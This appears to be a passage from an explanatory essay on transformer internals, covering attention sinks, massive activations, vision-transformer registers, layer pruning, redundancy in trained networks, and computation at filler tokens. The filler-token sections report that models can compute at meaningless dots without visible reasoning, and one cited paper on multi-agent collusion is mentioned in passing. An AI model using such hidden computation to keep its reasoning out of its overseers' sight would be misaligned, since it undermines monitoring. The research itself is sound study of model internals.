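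But an attention head can't give every token zero weight. It calculates a score for each available token and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which also turns logits into probabilities, so the weights always sum to one. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. As an invented example, suppose such a head can attend to three ordinary tokens, none of them an apostrophe, and gives each a score of 0. Each token gets a weight of one third, and the head adds the average of three irrelevant vectors to the residual stream.

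Now suppose there is also a first token with a score of 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 148/151, or 98 per cent, of the attention. If the vector that the head reads from it is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other tokens is an apostrophe with a score of 10, it gets more than 99 per cent of the attention, and the head has an effect. In the real head, the first token's vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

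*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In its example task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token, the sink, wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must have a sink at some position without a trigger. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, the model solved the task without a sink.

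The requirement that attention weights sum to one also seems to matter in models trained on ordinary text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a sink rate of 18 per cent with softmax. The rate fell to 0.4 per cent with a sigmoid function and no such requirement, while the model's loss stayed about the same. Restoring the requirement with the sigmoid raised the rate to 30 per cent.

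### Very large activations at the same positions

Sinks usually occur together with *massive activations*, a few entries of the residual stream that are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of these activations. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds them and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding their negative. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed multiplication to it in every prompt, which steers almost any token towards the direction that the MLP amplifies. Full stops and newlines can produce massive activations in a similar way.

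These huge numbers help create a sink because each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Suppose the stream at the first token is (1000, −500, 2, 3) in one prompt and (1000, −500, −4, 1) in another. Dividing each by its length gives about (0.894, −0.447, 0.002, 0.003) and (0.894, −0.447, −0.004, 0.001). The differences almost vanish, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector from the first token in every prompt and can learn to give it a consistently high score.

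*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. Its intervention against massive activations weakened sinks but did not eliminate them. Experiments by Sun and colleagues count against the stronger claim that sinks require massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying one part of the design at a time. Normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink rate only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. Another replacement for the usual normalisation cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink rate to 61 per cent. Massive activations are therefore a convenient way to make a sink, but models can learn to make one without them.

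### Giving heads an off switch

If sinks let heads rest, a model with a direct way of switching a head off shouldn't need them. One way to provide this is to add a constant, eᵇ, to the sum that softmax divides by, so that the weights can total less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary weights by

gate = 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᴸ),

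where L is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each score. With b = 5 and three tokens that score 0, L is 1.1 and the gate is 0.02, so the head is nearly off. If one token scores 10, the gate is 0.99. These are the same weights as in the example with the first token, so a sink whose vector is zero already works as a gate.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave models an explicit gate instead. It multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current residual stream. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In a 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Extra capacity doesn't explain this improvement, because a simpler version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79, while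 adding 400 million parameters as extra experts reached only 5.96. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gate's non-linearity and its ability to remove irrelevant output, so it needn't come from the reduced attention to the first token.

Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate, which helps show what the sink was doing. A separate gate for each head, calculated from the current stream, cut the sink rate from 46.0 to 6.4 per cent without changing perplexity. The rate stayed above 40 per cent with fixed gates and with gates that depended only on the token's position. Sinks became rare only when the model had another way to switch individual heads on and off according to context.

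The type of gate and its placement may matter too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the largest activations but changed the attention on the first token by no more than the variation between training runs. It also cites an experiment that gated the vectors that heads read rather than the heads' output. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30 per cent of the attention.

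The benefit of resting is less clear. Barbero and colleagues argue that it stops attention from mixing the tokens' representations too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the other positions if they had also removed the beginning marker. But Gemma's training texts probably all began with that marker, so removing it also gives the model an unfamiliar input. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and their own training runs supported this. But Sun and colleagues found almost the same sink rate with maximum lengths of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they trained a model only on predictions after the first 1,024 positions, the rate fell to 13 per cent without worsening perplexity. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

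A sink-like pattern can also have another cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Mamba, a type of model that has no softmax attention, so the softmax argument doesn't directly apply. The researchers had to derive attention-like weights from Mamba's equations to measure the pattern.

There is strong evidence that sinks in ordinary language models are mostly a resting state. They also respond to the task, since the apostrophe head rests only when it finds no apostrophe. Models that process both images and text may be different. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found that sinks in these models hold structured information about the whole input and influence the output.

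### Background patches as storage

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported that large vision transformers produced a few patch vectors of unusually large magnitude, typically in uninformative areas such as a plain background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts that these vectors, which looked like artefacts and made the model's attention maps noisy, contained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using these patches as a kind of memory.

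Researchers check this kind of claim by comparing the information they can recover from long vectors and from ordinary ones. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), for example, tries to use the longest 2 per cent of vectors to predict each patch's position, rebuild its part of the image, and classify the whole image. If a patch has become global memory, its vector should be good for classifying the image but poor for the two local tasks. Like any probe, though, these tests can find information the model never uses.

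Darcet and colleagues also added several blank tokens, called *registers*, to the input during training to give the model somewhere else to store the information. The patch representations became cleaner. This is the same kind of evidence that the gates provide for attention sinks, because in both cases the pattern fades when the model has a purpose-built substitute.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found a more direct way to control the pattern, through a small set of neurons that write the large values into the background patches. Activating these neurons at other positions in a trained model moved the long vectors there, so the researchers could use an extra token as a register without retraining. In models that combine images and text, this reduced the artefacts and made the text correspond better to the relevant parts of the image.

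*VGGT-Ω* (2026) gives each image in a set its own registers, uses them to exchange information between the images, and found them useful for other tasks too. This shows that registers can store and pass on global information, but its designers built the model to use registers this way, so it is weaker evidence about what background patches do in ordinary models.

Registers can also make attention maps misleading. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the token that summarises the image may get its information mainly from the registers. A map of its attention to the patches would then look clean but reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

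The best-supported explanation is that these patches store information. Whether the model relies on that information is harder to establish, because most of the evidence concerns what researchers can decode from the patches or how representations improve when the storage moves elsewhere.

### Layers that engineers can remove

Deleting layers gives a stronger impression of redundancy. Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed up to half the layers of a language model with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This doesn't show that those layers did nothing, because performance on mathematics was lost, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

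The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. In a hypothetical example, removing some layers lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9 to 99 per cent. Accuracy on a question with a one-token answer then drops by less than one percentage point. On a calculation that needs 100 correct tokens in a row, it drops from about 90 to 37 per cent, so layers that seemed dispensable on the short question would look essential here.

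Csordás and colleagues examined what the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute by skipping one layer at a time, mostly on ten mathematics problems. They measured how much each remaining layer's addition to the stream changed, relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the model's prediction about as much as skipping one in the first. So the later layers contribute to the answer, but they work largely independently of one another.

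The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for changes at later ones. For most layers in the second half, this had hardly any effect, so those layers were not producing intermediate results for later tokens to use. Consistent with this, the logit lens's provisional predictions moved steadily towards the final one from about the middle of the network onwards. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

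They also found that the models didn't use more layers for harder mathematics problems or for factual questions with more steps. When they matched the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

Csordás and colleagues did not find extra depth for longer chains, but this doesn't rule out the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5. A model can combine two facts in its earlier layers without using more depth for a question that needs four. The two groups also studied different models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models underused their depth across different sizes, kinds of training and levels of task difficulty.

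Newer methods of removing layers show how much the result depends on which layers engineers choose. Many methods delete layers whose input and output point in similar directions, but such a layer may leave most tokens almost unchanged and make a decisive correction to a few. *SimDiff* (2026) therefore also measures the size of a layer's changes, with one measure that is sensitive to rare, large changes. It removed a quarter of LLaMA2-7B while retaining over 91 per cent of the model's performance, and outperformed earlier methods on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

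After deleting layers, engineers can also repair the model by replacing them with a single matrix. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 53,000 pruned models from four families, covering every possible selection of layer groups. The best layers to remove were scattered through the network without repair but formed a continuous block with it. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers did up to 189 per cent worse than the best choice.

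A layer is therefore redundant only relative to a task and to whatever replaces it. If one matrix can replace a block of layers, the block was still computing something, though probably something simple. The later layers are best described as working but partly replaceable. It is still unknown how much of their work a shallower model could have learned to do.

### Dots between a question and its answer

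Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning first. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced that reasoning with dots, and the dots did not help the models they tested. This suggested that the benefit comes from the words in the reasoning, and that tokens without content don't help.

But the model runs all its layers at every dot, and later positions can read the resulting activations. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small transformer can learn to use this extra computation. The 34-million-parameter model had to decide whether a list contained three items that add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. In a simplified version with the list 2, 3, 5 and 9, the answer is yes, because 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. There are six pairs, so six dots can each hold the sum of one pair. The next layer checks whether adding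 another number from the list to any of these sums gives a last digit of zero, as adding 5 to 2 + 3 does.

On the full task, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots and failed without them. The dots help because the model can add all the pairs at the same time. They give it more positions to work in but no more layers, so they help much less when each step needs the result of the one before. The model learned to use the dots only after training on written solutions with this parallel structure.

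*Think before you speak* (2023) introduced a special "pause" token earlier in training, inserting it at random into the training text of models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this improved results on several benchmarks, but that adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Some newer models benefit from filler without any such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 between a problem and its answer and didn't let the models write any reasoning. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of their 13 models without and with the filler.

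| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and discarding those answers may have left the easier problems. The choice of filler also matters. In one test of Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to zero because the model abandoned the required answer format. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that some fillers raised scores on multiple-choice questions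 by up to 12.4 points, especially in smaller models, while others caused severe losses.

### Does the model compute at the dots?

The dots might improve accuracy without the model using them to work on the problem, by changing the distance between question and answer or how the model distributes its attention. Brauer and colleagues therefore examined the activations at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 per cent.

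In another task, the models had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The logit lens showed one number at the early dots, the other at later dots, and their sum just before the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

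To test whether the answer depends on these activations, the researchers took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts. They ran one problem, saved what later attention heads read from its dots, and copied this into a run on the other problem. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and it came top in 13 per cent of cases. This low rate is unsurprising, since the model could still read the original question directly.

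In the task with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where one number was readable produced 93 per cent of the full effect, while copying the other 41 had little effect. These copying results are much stronger evidence than the improvement in accuracy, because the activations at the dots carried specific information from one problem to the other.

Baherwani and colleagues found a different result in Qwen3-235B. On multiplication problems without worked examples, filler raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. When they prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. Without access to the question, those positions couldn't have processed it, so the gain in this case must have another source.

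*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes that meaningless tokens help by shifting the activations of meaningful ones. In support, it describes a method that improves reasoning by adjusting activations directly, without extra tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because filler placed after a question can't change how the model has already represented the question. In Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the same filler came before the problem.

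Filler positions hold useful computation in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at least on problems with clear intermediate values. In Qwen3-235B, some of the benefit of filler comes from something other than computation at those positions. Researchers also don't have to insert the filler themselves. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent. But the examples and the instruction prompted it to add the dots, which is different from choosing to add them because a problem is hard.

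### Punctuation

Punctuation is a natural place to look for the same effect in ordinary text, because a full stop adds little meaning but comes after a complete sentence. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that the activations at commas, articles and other minor tokens contain a surprising amount of information about the context. Removing these tokens lowered performance on MMLU and on a test of long texts, but it also made the text ungrammatical, which could have caused some of the drop.

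*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set activations to zero rather than changing the text. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance remained high when the researchers erased almost everything except the activations at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they erased only those activations. Punctuation was therefore both sufficient and necessary in those layers, but other models didn't follow this pattern. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of them.

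GPT-2 may have collapsed because erasing the full stops removed information stored there, but full stops can also act as attention sinks, tokens that receive attention a head doesn't need elsewhere. Losing those sinks may have contributed to the collapse. The opposite test is harder to explain by attention sinks alone. If GPT-2 can still answer after losing nearly everything except the punctuation, the information it needs must be available there.

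The copying test that Brauer and colleagues used on dots could help to show whether full stops store information in other models. If a full stop is only an attention sink, replacing its activation with one from another text should change little, because a sink's activation is nearly the same in every text. If it stores information about the sentence, the model's answer should shift towards the other text. Until researchers run such a test, punctuation seems to store information in GPT-2, but the question remains open for the newer models.

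## Why training leaves redundant structure

The cause of attention sinks is fairly clear. Softmax forces each head to put its attention somewhere. The cause of backup heads and duplicate neurons is less obvious, and Ahmad and colleagues describe why models can compensate for lost components as an open question. Training may preserve redundancy because it is useful, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, can also produce duplicates when nothing in training rewards redundancy.

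### Two units where one would do

Suppose two identical units multiply an input of 1 by their weights, w₁ and w₂, and the network adds the results. The correct output is 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The loss is lowest whenever the weights sum to 2, however that sum is divided between them.

Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on how strongly the weight affects the loss. Here the two weights have the same effect, so each step changes them equally and the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 1.1 and 0.9. If the model answers correctly whenever the output exceeds 0.5, either unit alone is now enough, and a researcher who ablates one will find that the model still answers correctly. No unit was ever missing during training, and both weights grew because increasing either one reduced the loss.

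Developers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared weights. The table compares three splits, all with zero loss.

| Split | Sum of squares | Sum of sizes | Units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 | 34 | 8 | 2 |

The squared penalty is lowest when the weight is split equally, as it is when researchers fit a probe to two copies of the same information. During training, the penalty shrinks the difference between the weights a little at each step, so weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end up almost equal.

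This result assumes that each unit has only one trainable weight, but a real neuron has both input and output weights. If its input weight is a and its output weight is b, it contributes ab. The smallest penalty for one neuron to contribute 2 is 4, with both weights set to √2. Two neurons that contribute 1 each, with all weights set to 1, have a penalty of 2 each, which also totals 4. So weight decay doesn't always favour duplicates, but in this case it doesn't remove them either.

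### Flat directions and surplus heads

In the two-unit network, we can raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount without changing the loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this freedom degeneracy in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose counting a network's *effective parameters*, which in simple cases means subtracting the number of free directions from the number of weights. The two-unit network has two weights and one free direction, so it has one effective parameter.

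Free directions also make a solution easier to find by chance. The settings that keep the loss below 0.01 form a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 makes the strip 10 times narrower. If the loss fixed both weights separately, the region would be a disc, and the same change would shrink its area by a factor of 100. At low loss, solutions with more free directions therefore tend to occupy more of the space of possible weights. The theory that Bushnaq and colleagues build on predicts a bias towards such solutions, but it describes an idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited data. They had to modify it for networks that stop training before they reach a minimum.

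Attention heads can have the same freedom. If two heads in a layer always attend to the same tokens, one can take over part of what the other carries without changing the output. For heads 64 numbers wide, this adds 2 × 64², or 8,192, free directions. Training then leaves the split of information between the two heads largely arbitrary, which undermines a search for "the" head that carries a particular piece of it.

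Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed redundancy in a small transformer. The model saw two labelled images and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. It solved the task with induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it. The model reached about 98 per cent accuracy with only the strongest of the second layer's eight heads active, and about the same with only the other seven active. Singh and colleagues had not used dropout or any similar technique that might have encouraged duplicates.

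They then trained the model again with only one of the eight heads active. Whichever head they kept, the model reached the same near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) claims that gradient descent needs surplus capacity to escape poor solutions. If so, capacity that was useful during training could become dispensable afterwards, which would help explain why engineers can prune heads and remove whole layers. But the single-head runs show that surplus capacity isn't always necessary even during training, at least on a simple task.

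### Noise that rewards spreading

Dropout favors spreading a computation across several units. Suppose we switch off each of the two units at random half the time and double the output of any unit that remains, to keep the average the same. With weights of 1 and 1, the four equally likely outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the average squared error from the target of 2 is 2. With weights of 2 and 0, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so the average squared error is 4.

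Unlike weight decay, dropout still favours the equal split when the input weights are trainable, because it acts on each unit's contribution. It also creates conditions in which a spare would be useful, since it often removes one unit and leaves the other. In an extreme case, Vigouroux and Sharkey forced a transformer to learn a task twice by switching off layers during training.

However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Measuring how much dropout adds would require training the same language model with and without it and comparing the backups, which none of these experiments did.

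### Leftovers from earlier training

A redundant component may also have been useful earlier in training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who explain a finished model without looking at how it developed. She compares some structures to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, and others to stretches of DNA that have no effect on the body. Language models rely on short sequences of words early in training and learn more complex grammar later. Components that supported the earlier strategy could remain after the model has replaced it. Saphra proposes repeating any analysis on several *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

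In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how Pythia-1b handled subject-verb agreement during training, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The model had learned the task after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that stage, two attention heads in the last layer carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position before the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. One of the original heads still carried the information, but more weakly.

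The circuit also tended to shrink after the model learned the task, though unevenly. At the subject, the number of neurons needed for at least half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the ten runs of a smaller model, the number jumped exactly when the training loss spiked. Someone who studied only the finished model might have looked for a purpose in neurons that joined the circuit during such a spike.

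The surviving head in Pythia-1b could be a leftover, but it still affects the verb. In the two-unit example, once the sum of the weights is right, removing either unit wouldn't lower the loss. A head that is no longer the most important could persist for the same reason. Yao and colleagues haven't explained why the circuit changes, but they suggest that the diffuse early version acts as scaffolding for the sparser one.

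A single attention head could also contain leftover structure. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear in Pythia models around training step 1,000. Heads that carry a compact representation of the task appear around step 16,000 and seem to develop from induction heads. Some of the copying these later heads do might therefore be left over from when they were induction heads.

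### Identical parts and different parts

Redundancy may still be useful. Biologists distinguish strict redundancy, where identical parts do the same job, from *degeneracy*. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. (Bushnaq and colleagues use the word differently, to refer to free directions.) In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of neurons that produce the same rhythm although their ion channels and synapses have quite different properties. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

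The distinction matters because identical parts fail on the same inputs. Suppose a model stores a feature in superposition, so that a reading of 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent", but other features add interference with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the interference is normally distributed and the threshold is 0.5, the model misreads an absent feature as present about 16 per cent of the time. If it averages four copies with independent interference, the standard deviation halves and the error rate falls to about 2 per cent. Four copies along the same direction would have the same interference, so averaging them would not reduce the error rate. Error correction is therefore a possible reason for a model to store a feature several times in different ways, though this example does not show that real models do so.

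Parts that overlap on one task can differ on others. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the second "John", but an induction head can also continue a repeated phrase. If we tested only sentences about Mary and John, one kind of head would look unnecessary. In biology, James Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) argues that such partial overlap makes systems robust, because many parts can each take over for some of the others.

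The experimental evidence that redundancy helps neural networks is less specific. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, report that networks trained to fill in missing parts of their input generalised best at an intermediate level of redundancy. But they define redundancy as statistical dependence between the parts of a representation, and two units can depend strongly on each other even if neither could replace the other. Their experiments were also meant to illustrate a theory rather than to test rival explanations. They cite other work showing that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. This finding is consistent with error correction only if the neurons' errors differ, and it is equally consistent with the two-unit example.

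*Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that researchers can misread experiments on animals with a deleted gene, because living systems compensate continually. Unlike an animal, which can adapt over weeks, a language model has fixed weights during an ablation. Whatever compensates must therefore already be in the model, and training must explain why it is there.

### What a part does and what training selected it for

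Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means for a part to have a function. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of the system. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, so it has a function in Cummins's sense relative to that ability. But hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function in Wright's sense and making noise is not.

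Ablation and patching can establish functions in the first sense. The second sense requires a history of selection, and it isn't obvious that training provides one. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce at different rates, whereas gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single network. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection acting on the network's parameters. It considers the objection that the gradient directs the changes, so they aren't random, and replies that allowing biased variation does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent as a strong, highly directed selective force that amplifies weight patterns which reduce error.

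For questions about redundancy, whether an effect explains the weights matters more than whether we use the word "selection". Gradient descent is more direct than evolution here, since it changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss. However, it adds up a weight's effects over many examples, so a weight may grow because of one effect and produce another as a side effect. Weight decay and the random starting point also shape weights in ways that have little to do with their usefulness.

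In the two-unit example, training selected both units for raising the output. It didn't select either for compensating for the other's absence, because neither was ever absent during training. A unit can therefore be a backup in Cummins's sense, because it compensates when the other is ablated, without being one in Wright's sense, which requires that it was selected for doing so.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when researchers measure each component only in the intact model, even if they measure how the output responds to small changes in it. Ordinary gradient descent has the same limitation because it also relies on the response to small changes in the intact model. If a component stays perfectly dormant on every training input, minimizing the loss does nothing to preserve it, and weight decay gradually erodes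 any weights that serve only that component. Real backups must therefore do something on some training inputs, benefit from noise such as dropout, share their weights with an active function, or be leftovers that haven't yet faded. Rushing and Nanda observed that backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text, which supports the first possibility.

### When compensation forms

Training checkpoints can show whether a compensating component forms alongside the component it compensates for or only afterwards. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked the heads that lower the score of a repeated name. During training, models go through a stage where they do worse than chance at choosing between the repeated name and the other one. When performance was lowest, the head that does most of the suppressing in the finished 160-million-parameter model gave less than 1 per cent of its attention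 to the repeated name's second mention. A thousand steps later, as performance began to recover, it gave 85 per cent. Two larger models showed the same contrast. The order suggests that training strengthened suppression once copying had become a source of error. If so, correcting that error is enough to explain the suppression, and any self-repair that occurs when ablation releases the suppression is a side effect.

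The number of heads of one type can also grow late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports the number of retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2. It stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens of training and then rose about 3.5-fold. As it rose, the average head's query weights became weaker by one measure. The model may have been spreading the same work over more heads, but the data come from a single run, and a count doesn't show whether the new heads can replace the old ones.

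Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, measured compensation during training. They trained small transformers on two versions of artificial sequences divided into segments. In one version, a hidden variable influenced every segment, much as an article's topic influences all its paragraphs. The other version had similar surface statistics but no such variable. At regular intervals during training, they switched off one attention head at a time and checked whether later layers contributed more to the correct token. Compensation appeared in models trained on the first version and stayed near zero in the others. The result for whole layers was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

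In larger models, the researchers measured only the effect of removing whole layers. A model trained on an artificial grammar compensated substantially for the removed layers, as did OLMo-1B, which was trained on ordinary text. A model trained on word sequences without any deeper structure did not. In both models that compensated, the compensation appeared in the deeper layers very early in training and later settled in the middle ones.

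Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the data. If every paragraph contains evidence of the topic, different heads can learn to read different paragraphs, and once several have supplied their evidence, another adds little. This would be degeneracy in the biological sense. Training would have selected each head for the evidence it reads, without needing to select any head as a backup.

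The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Removing the hidden variable also removes much of what the heads could usefully do, so later layers may have had less to compensate for. The measure counts any increase in a later component's contribution, so it can't distinguish a component that acts as a backup from one that has stopped opposing the removed head. The theorem also concludes that removing one of the specialised units does not, on average, lower the correct token's score, whereas researchers usually find only partial repair in language models.

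### Removing the benefit or adding a cost

Saphra notes that causal claims about training still require interventions. One such intervention is to retrain a model without the supposed benefit and see whether the component forms anyway. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) did something close to this for induction heads. It left selected tokens out of the loss, which suppressed copying throughout training. This is good evidence that models normally learn to copy because training rewards it.

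A similar experiment on backup heads would leave out the tokens on which the primary heads contribute little. If the backups still formed, their usefulness on those tokens couldn't be the reason they exist. Singh and colleagues' single-head runs don't test this kind of explanation, because they removed the duplicate heads rather than the benefit of having them. The runs show that extra heads speed up learning, but gradient descent strengthened each head because it reduced the loss at the time, not because it would speed up later learning.

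Researchers could also add a penalty for activity and see which components survive. As the table of splits shows, a fixed penalty for each unit in use is lower for a single unit than for a pair, a penalty proportional to the size of each contribution is the same for one unit as for an equal pair, and a squared penalty is lower for the pair. Only the first would discourage a duplicate that brings no benefit of its own. Weight decay isn't a substitute, since it penalises weights whether or not the component is active. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Rohweder and colleagues tested an activity penalty, although it could separate duplicates that improve predictions from those that do no harm.

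Training could have preserved some seemingly redundant parts of a model for the few inputs that need them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses parameter decomposition to find directions in the weights that a model can do without on some inputs but not on others. Researchers can test such parts on rare inputs without retraining the model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared rare and common words and found no reliable sign of such specialisation. It could have missed small differences, because its chance of detecting an advantage reached 80 per cent only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections in their circuits to *spandrels*, a biological term for by-products that natural selection didn't favour for their own sake. But they attribute these connections to the search for circuits, so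 we can infer little from the analogy about what training selected.

The older agreement head in Pythia-1b would be a good subject for this kind of test. Yao and colleagues reduced the model's main route to 18 neurons and the newer head. This circuit worked on several kinds of sentence but failed on sentences with an added adverb. If ablating the older head impairs agreement more on those sentences than on others, the head probably isn't just a leftover.

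## Separating deliberate from automatic processing

To test whether a model produces a pattern because the task needs it, researchers have to keep the input fixed and change the task. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first looked for content the model could put into words, then tested whether the model also uses that content in other ways. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), which applies their method, describes this *verbalizable* content as information a model doesn't output but could if asked.

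### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers would add nothing. The *Jacobian lens*, or *J-lens*, estimates what those layers would do with the activation on average. A slight change to one entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the entries of the final stream, both at the same token position and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions:

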